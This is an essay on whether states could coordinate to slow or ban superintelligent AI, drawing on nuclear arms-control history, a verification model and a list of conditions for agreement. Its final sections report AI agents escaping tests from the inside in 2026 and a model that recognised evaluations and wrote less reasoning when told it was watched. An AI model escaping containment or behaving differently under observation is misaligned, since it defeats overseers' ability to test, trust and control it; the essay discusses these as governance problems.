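In September, after Amodei and other chief executives had called for the industry to pace itself, Miotti wrote that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The ban he proposes would cover only autonomous systems powerful enough to overpower humanity and would let other AI development continue. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he also argues that AI's abilities are growing far faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them.

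Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills to ban superintelligent AI in Britain and the United States. The British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, would also require the government to seek an international ban. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of parliament and peers had asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach.

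Miotti's claim that slowing down would do nothing is true only if safety researchers would achieve nothing with the extra time. If anything, the widening gap he describes suggests that slowing down would help, because researchers would have a chance to catch up. His case is stronger on enforcement, since companies can interpret a promise to go slower as they like, and even Carlsmith allows that governments might find it simpler to agree on a complete halt.

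Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, objects that a ban could block the tools people need against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine. Miotti can answer that narrower systems would remain legal, but it is uncertain how much they could do. Carlsmith expects that giving up highly capable, general and autonomous systems would sacrifice more than its advocates hope.

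Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Miotti in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they treat doom as almost certain and call for a worldwide halt to advanced AI and to research on better algorithms. Their conclusion is consistent with Bostrom's model, in which it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress. If safety work cut the risk by even 1% a year, it would be best to wait 35 years and then launch. They therefore disagree with Bostrom largely about how dangerous superintelligence is and whether anybody can make it safer.

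### A slowdown, a pause or a ban?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but they don't want a permanent ban. They hope to make people more intelligent, for example by genetic engineering, and have those people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any method that relies on biological brains to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the improved people and wait for them to do the research.

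| | Short slowdown (months to a few years) | Long pause (a decade or more) | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths that superintelligence might have prevented | Up to 60 million a year | Up to about 600 million in ten years | Eventually, those of nearly everyone alive today |
| Use of the time | Testing and alignment research | Slower research, or improving human intelligence | Living without superintelligence |
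| Enforcement | A developer's own lead, or checks on large data centres | Checks on chips almost everywhere, and probably on research | The same, without end |
| Jump in capability at the end | Fairly small | Large, unless chips and algorithms stop improving | None while the ban holds |

Evidence that researchers could make a system much safer in a year supports a short slowdown and counts against a permanent ban. Evidence that alignment is nearly impossible supports a ban and counts against a short slowdown. The objection that a ban would condemn everybody alive to die of old age has little force against a six-month delay. A company can safely pause within its own lead, but that isn't evidence either way on whether states could keep a treaty for 30 years.

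Some proposals are hard to classify as a pause or a ban because their length depends on a condition. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt calls for a halt until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports it. Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's upper house, calls this a pause, but it would be a ban if scientists never agreed. Bostrom fears that even a brief moratorium could last indefinitely, because whoever was in charge when it was due to end could always find a reason to wait a little longer. Carlsmith thinks that giving up superintelligence for ever would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that it is possible because somebody would eventually get around the ban.

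## Under what conditions is coordination plausible?

States have often negotiated limits on weapons that frightened them. The results range from a plan that failed within months to a test ban that has held for more than 60 years.

### The record of arms control

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had its bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, America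 would have disarmed before anybody could check Soviet laboratories. Neither government would accept the risk it faced under the other's proposal. The plan lapsed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The Partial Test Ban of 1963 required much less. Fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently brought the superpowers close to war. America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests, which they couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes with the instruments of the time. In talks on a complete ban, the Americans had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets had offered no more than three. The treaty has held, apart from leaks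 from some underground explosions. But both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before, so it did far more for public health than for disarmament.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty because new nuclear states threatened them both, and many smaller countries signed because they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left and tested a bomb, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. Part of the treaty's success is due to American alliances,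 which gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb.

The American and Soviet missile treaties began with SALT I in 1972, which froze the number of missile launchers. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, and both countries went on to put several warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles and let inspectors verify this. These treaties lasted for decades but did not survive the decline in relations. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, according to HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how, in 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons. The treaty expired in February 2026. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) argues that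 verified agreements, along with a good deal of luck, kept the arms race from getting worse.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. President Nixon had already given up America's germ weapons, partly because they seemed of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons, so a ban seemed to require little sacrifice. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

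The Soviet programme's record is discouraging for anyone who hopes that whistleblowers will expose secret AI projects. If it employed an average of 20,000 people over 16 years, its one decisive report amounts to about one per 320,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret project with 200 staff would have about a 0.06% chance of exposure each year. The rate may have been low because most of the Soviet staff knew only their own part of the work, but a government could organise an AI project in the same way.

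Arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to War on the Rocks, an American site on security policy. In the agreements that worked, the parties' ability to observe each other's conduct mattered more than how hostile they were.

### Why states refuse inspectors

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse arms control because inspectors would learn things an attacker could use. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete on this account because a state could let its rival detect any cheating by giving inspectors enough access. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to reassure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that either becomes vulnerable to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection does both.

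A simplified form of their model shows how much inspection a deal needs. A state that cheats pays a cost k to arm in secret, and in a given period it succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, its rival detects the attempt with probability τ. S is what the two sides gain in total by avoiding an arms race, all of which the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat would be, once armed, than with no deal. Ignoring a small discount for delay, the deal deters cheating if

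(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that S is 40, k is 2, λ is 0.2 and G is 100. The rival then needs a 31% chance of detecting an attempt. If the prize G doubles to 200, it needs 94%. If G stays at 100 but secret arming becomes twice as likely to succeed, it needs 92%. Suppose also that any inspection regime with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The two states could then agree only in the first case. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

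The interwar navies are a clear example of states limiting arms without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so the great powers could limit them and rely on spies and newspapers to detect violations. They could not do the same for aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

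Iraq suffered the most from this problem. Its government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. He had reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States went to war over weapons that did not exist.

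Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and military secrecy. For the INF Treaty, the Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They later settled for close monitoring of one production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country.

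Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, with similar results. The theory explains what states chose to limit better than it explains why they wanted limits. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* emphasises the fear of catastrophe that drove Cold War negotiators, and says nothing comparable has happened since to revive it. The two explanations are compatible, because fear increases what both sides think they would gain from a deal. In the example above, if S is halved from 40 to 20, the chance of detection that the rival needs rises from 31% to 88%.

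Missiles are a pure expense that most governments would be glad to cut, whereas AI data centres earn money. Governments would gain mainly safety from limiting data centres, so a government that thinks the danger is small will see little benefit and will demand almost perfect inspection.

### Battleships, aircraft and model weights

How hard AI would be to limit depends on which part of it an agreement covered. Giant data centres, like battleships, take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so two countries could probably agree not to build more of them and check compliance with satellites alone. What the data centres are used for would be harder to limit, as with aircraft, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

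Inspectors would therefore have to enter the site, where they would be near the model's weights. Weights are much easier to steal than the American missiles that Soviet inspectors saw. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a thief could copy it over an ordinary 100-megabit connection in about 22 hours. Inspectors would also learn how the site gets its power and cooling, which would help a saboteur.

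The two countries would object to inspection for different reasons. America, which is ahead, has more to lose from theft. But civilian companies own most of its data centres and publicise them, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm an open society less. China's government keeps more of its affairs secret, so inspectors might learn more that it wanted to hide. In the Cold War, the more open United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

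Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect both sides and report only whether each was complying. For data centres, a jointly built device could do part of that job, much as the sensor did for missiles. But one side's spies can compromise a neutral inspectorate, as happened in Iraq, and a team with access to the world's most valuable AI models would be a major target for intelligence agencies.

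Their argument also favours limits over abolition. A rival's hundred secret nuclear weapons threaten a state with none more than a state with a hundred of its own, so a ban needs closer monitoring than a limit. Similarly, if America and China both kept today's AI, neither would gain much by secretly building a slightly better model. But this no longer holds if the secret model can improve itself, because a small advantage might then grow before anybody noticed it.

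Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have solved the aircraft and army problem by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban, but it would have wrecked the civilian economy. Inference-only chips offer a similar gain in simplicity with less economic harm, because people could keep using existing models.

### The conditions

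The cases and the theory suggest eight conditions for a lasting agreement. AI comes closest to meeting the condition that few parties need to agree. America has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The American and Chinese governments therefore have authority over roughly 90% of it.

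On the same figures, a freeze at present levels would fix a ratio of five to one, which makes parity a problem. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed America, Britain and Japan capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented even that smaller gap, and Japan abandoned the limits in the mid-1930s. China would probably want a common ceiling, or something valuable in return for accepting a lower one.

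| Condition | Why it matters | Evidence for AI in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared belief that the danger is real | Otherwise the gains from a deal look small, and each side expects the other to race | Both leaders favour human control; neither accepts a slowdown | A serious accident, or evidence that both governments can examine |
| Detectable breaches | A cheat has to expect exposure before it succeeds | Large sites are visible; small ones and better algorithms often aren't | A full count of chips; slower progress in algorithms |
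| Tolerable inspection | States refuse checks that leave them open to attack or theft | Neither power has offered to admit the other's inspectors | A joint trial at one site, with devices that report only compliance |
| Few decisive parties | Every extra party can refuse or cheat | Two countries have about 90% of capacity, but open-weight models are only months behind | This gets worse as training becomes cheaper |
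| Rough parity or compensation | The weaker side won't accept permanent inferiority, and the leader wants something for its lead | A five-to-one gap in capacity; tighter American chip controls | A common ceiling, chip sales or shared benefits |
| Credible response to cheating | Detection deters nobody if nothing follows | Sanctions and export controls exist; the powers have agreed no penalties | Penalties settled in advance that take effect within weeks |
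| Leaders able to bind companies and successors | Rivals need to know that a promise will outlast its maker | A voluntary accord in America; no law in either country that limits the frontier | Legislation in both countries |
| Safe custody of existing systems | Theft or escape could undo restraint without any new training | Agents broke out of tests in 2026; developers' security is weak | Security that can resist a state; fewer copies; trustworthy tests |

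### What is missing most

Shared belief is the most important missing condition, because governments that had it would have a reason to work on all the others. In September, Trump rejected a slowdown. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes China's Global Times as calling Dario Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and reports that Xi dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The American public is more receptive. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two-thirds think AI is moving too fast. But both leaders have to share this opinion, and each has to know that the other does.

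Companies own most of the evidence that might persuade governments. Infobae reported that Christiano complained about this in his second Toronto lecture, citing METR's work at Anthropic as an example. Chinese officials have even less reason than the American public to rely on findings that an American company has redacted.

Some people expect a disaster to change leaders' minds. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris say they expect a deadly AI incident, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. Their company, Gladstone AI, wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government. In their example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline and a test ban within a year, but both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba. After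 a blackout, each government might suspect the other of an attack, and generals might respond by demanding better AI. Depending on a disaster is also a terrible plan, since the first one large enough to change minds might be too large to recover from.

The next condition is that existing systems are kept secure. A treaty can't create good security, which takes years to build. Security also affects whether developers will accept inspection, because a developer that can't protect its weights from theft will not want foreign inspectors near them. Either country could start improving its security now, without the other's agreement.

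Inspection ranks third because it would be a mistake to leave it until leaders want a deal. The Harrises say that today's technology can't confirm with confidence that China has stopped. If a crisis led Trump and Xi to negotiate, they would need working equipment within weeks, but engineers would need perhaps a year to prepare it. Governments could fund prototypes now for a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre.

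The ability to bind companies and successors ranks fourth. The Harrises call a treaty a non-starter because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it. That is a serious obstacle, but Congress approved the missile limits in SALT I by a joint resolution, which needed only ordinary majorities. An agreement made that way is easier to approve, but it would bind later presidents no more firmly than a treaty would, and a later president withdrew from the INF Treaty even though the Senate had approved it.

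A government can bind companies more easily than it can bind its successors, but it does need to bind them. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Amodei now wants legislation, and his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, lists five elements that he thinks any effective law should include at a minimum, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. China's government can give its companies orders more easily, though outsiders would have more trouble finding out whether it had done so.

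Compensation and penalties matter less at this stage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, whether a deal is possible depends on whether it would produce gains, not on how the parties divide them. Japan's departure from the naval treaties suggests that the division affects how long a deal lasts. Still, two governments that badly wanted an agreement could already bargain with chips, market access and sanctions.

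### An order of steps

Christiano gave his third Hinton Lecture in Toronto on 11 November. *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) gives its title as "Governing transformative AI" and its subject as scientific oversight, shared safety standards and international cooperation. In their account of the series, Christiano and Wiblin describe proposals ranging from transparency and shared standards to international coordination, and what slowing down would involve. Christiano wants all of this, including the slowdown, to start immediately.

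This order avoids the difficulty that defeated the Baruch Plan. Transparency about dangerous incidents and capabilities exposes a country to little risk, and it would give both governments some of the evidence they lack. Shared standards would then give them a common definition of "dangerous". They have none now, since nine of the 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times. Each side would have some experience of the other's honesty before it had to accept a painful limit.

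An early slowdown is the part of coordination that requires a sacrifice before anyone has verified anything. America could accept that if the slowdown stayed within its lead, which is probably about seven months. But the slowdown would be hard to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he prefers pacing to a pause. A country that can't measure its own pace will have trouble proving to a rival that it has slowed down.

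Other people would take the steps in a different order or stop sooner:

- Amodei's three steps leave China until last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that even at the slower pace he wants, progress "will still seem fast".
- The Korea Times article recommends going from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body.
- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

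Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. Lifland notes that Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Amodei hardly mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so China has to be involved. Amodei's order, which leaves China until last, is sensible if a year of extra work would be enough, but if the work would take ten years, America would use up its lead before the most important negotiation begins.

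Early steps also don't guarantee later ones. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Christiano's sequence of steps would be more convincing with deadlines, so that a government that had published its incident reports but not agreed to standards in time would have to explain why.

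### Is AI too useful to limit?

Many people think the comparison with nuclear weapons is a mistake. A bomb is useful to its owner only as a threat, so governments could limit missiles without taking anything useful away from millions of voters. AI, by contrast, writes software and helps doctors. Amodei wants to slow its development, but he also believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in his second essay he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

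Aaron Scher of MIRI, who favours a treaty, concedes much of this in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* He says that private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. AI also becomes both more useful and more dangerous as it grows more capable, and people don't yet fear it as they fear germs and bombs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but he says the market for them was worth only about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. Comparing sales with a company's market value exaggerates the difference, but it is still very large.

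The objection is correct about existing AI but less persuasive about the next generation, which only a few companies have and no hospital yet depends on. A limit on new training would deprive people of possibly enormous future benefits, but voters usually mind less about never getting a product than about having the government take one away.

Nuclear technology is useful, as AI is, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty works as well as it does because states distinguished reactors, which many countries may have, from the enrichment of uranium to weapons grade, which inspectors look for. Chips that can train large models might give inspectors something similar to look for in AI, because they are scarce, expensive and physical.

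The comparison with nuclear material no longer holds once somebody has trained the model. A country that gives away enriched uranium has less of it, but a model's owner still has the weights after someone copies them. Controlling a finished model is therefore more like keeping a secret than guarding a material, and Soviet spies obtained atomic secrets despite efforts to protect them. This is a reason to set limits before training, when there are only chips to control.

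The nuclear comparison overstates how hard restraint should be in one respect. Scher observes that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owner. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. But few governments seem to believe it, so the problem of shared belief remains.

### What restraint needs from containment

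Even if everyone complied with a halt to training, the most capable existing models would still be running, and somebody would have to keep them under control until the halt ended. Paul Christiano's case for slowing down depends on this. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful AI and then delayed its release for safety, there was a good chance that the system, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen. The technology would then be in the hands of somebody who was not delaying for safety.

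A halt would make stealing a model more tempting. A stolen model soon goes out of date while companies keep releasing better ones, but it would stay at the frontier throughout a ten-year halt. The thief would also avoid a training run that inspectors could detect.

The more sites hold a model's weights, the more likely a loss becomes. If each site has a 1% chance a year of losing the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss over ten years is 18% with two sites and 87% with 20. A popular model has to run on many chips in many places, so a pause that lets everybody keep using the best AI also increases the number of targets. States could keep the most capable models at a few guarded sites and let weaker ones circulate, but customers would then have less access to the best models.

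Custody must guard against escape as well as theft, since the agents that got loose in 2026 did so from the inside. It also requires knowing how a model tends to behave, and the tests for this are becoming less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. When researchers told the model that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

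This is still much easier than containing a superintelligence. People would already have used and studied the systems in custody, which would not become more capable unless someone let them work on improving themselves. Guards could correct a mistake and try again, which might be impossible with a system far cleverer than they are. Restraint therefore relies on containment that developers have not yet achieved but might plausibly achieve.

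Better control would not remove the need for agreement, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still help that owner build a weapon. Christiano (2016) argued in *Handling destructive technology* that solving AI control would only be "delaying the inevitable" as far as global coordination was concerned, though he thought it very much worth doing.

The parties would also have to decide in advance what to do when a model is stolen. If an American model turned up on Chinese servers, Beijing might truthfully say that criminals had put it there, but Washington could not easily verify this. Without an agreed procedure for reporting a theft and deleting the copies, a single theft could end the agreement even though neither government had broken it.
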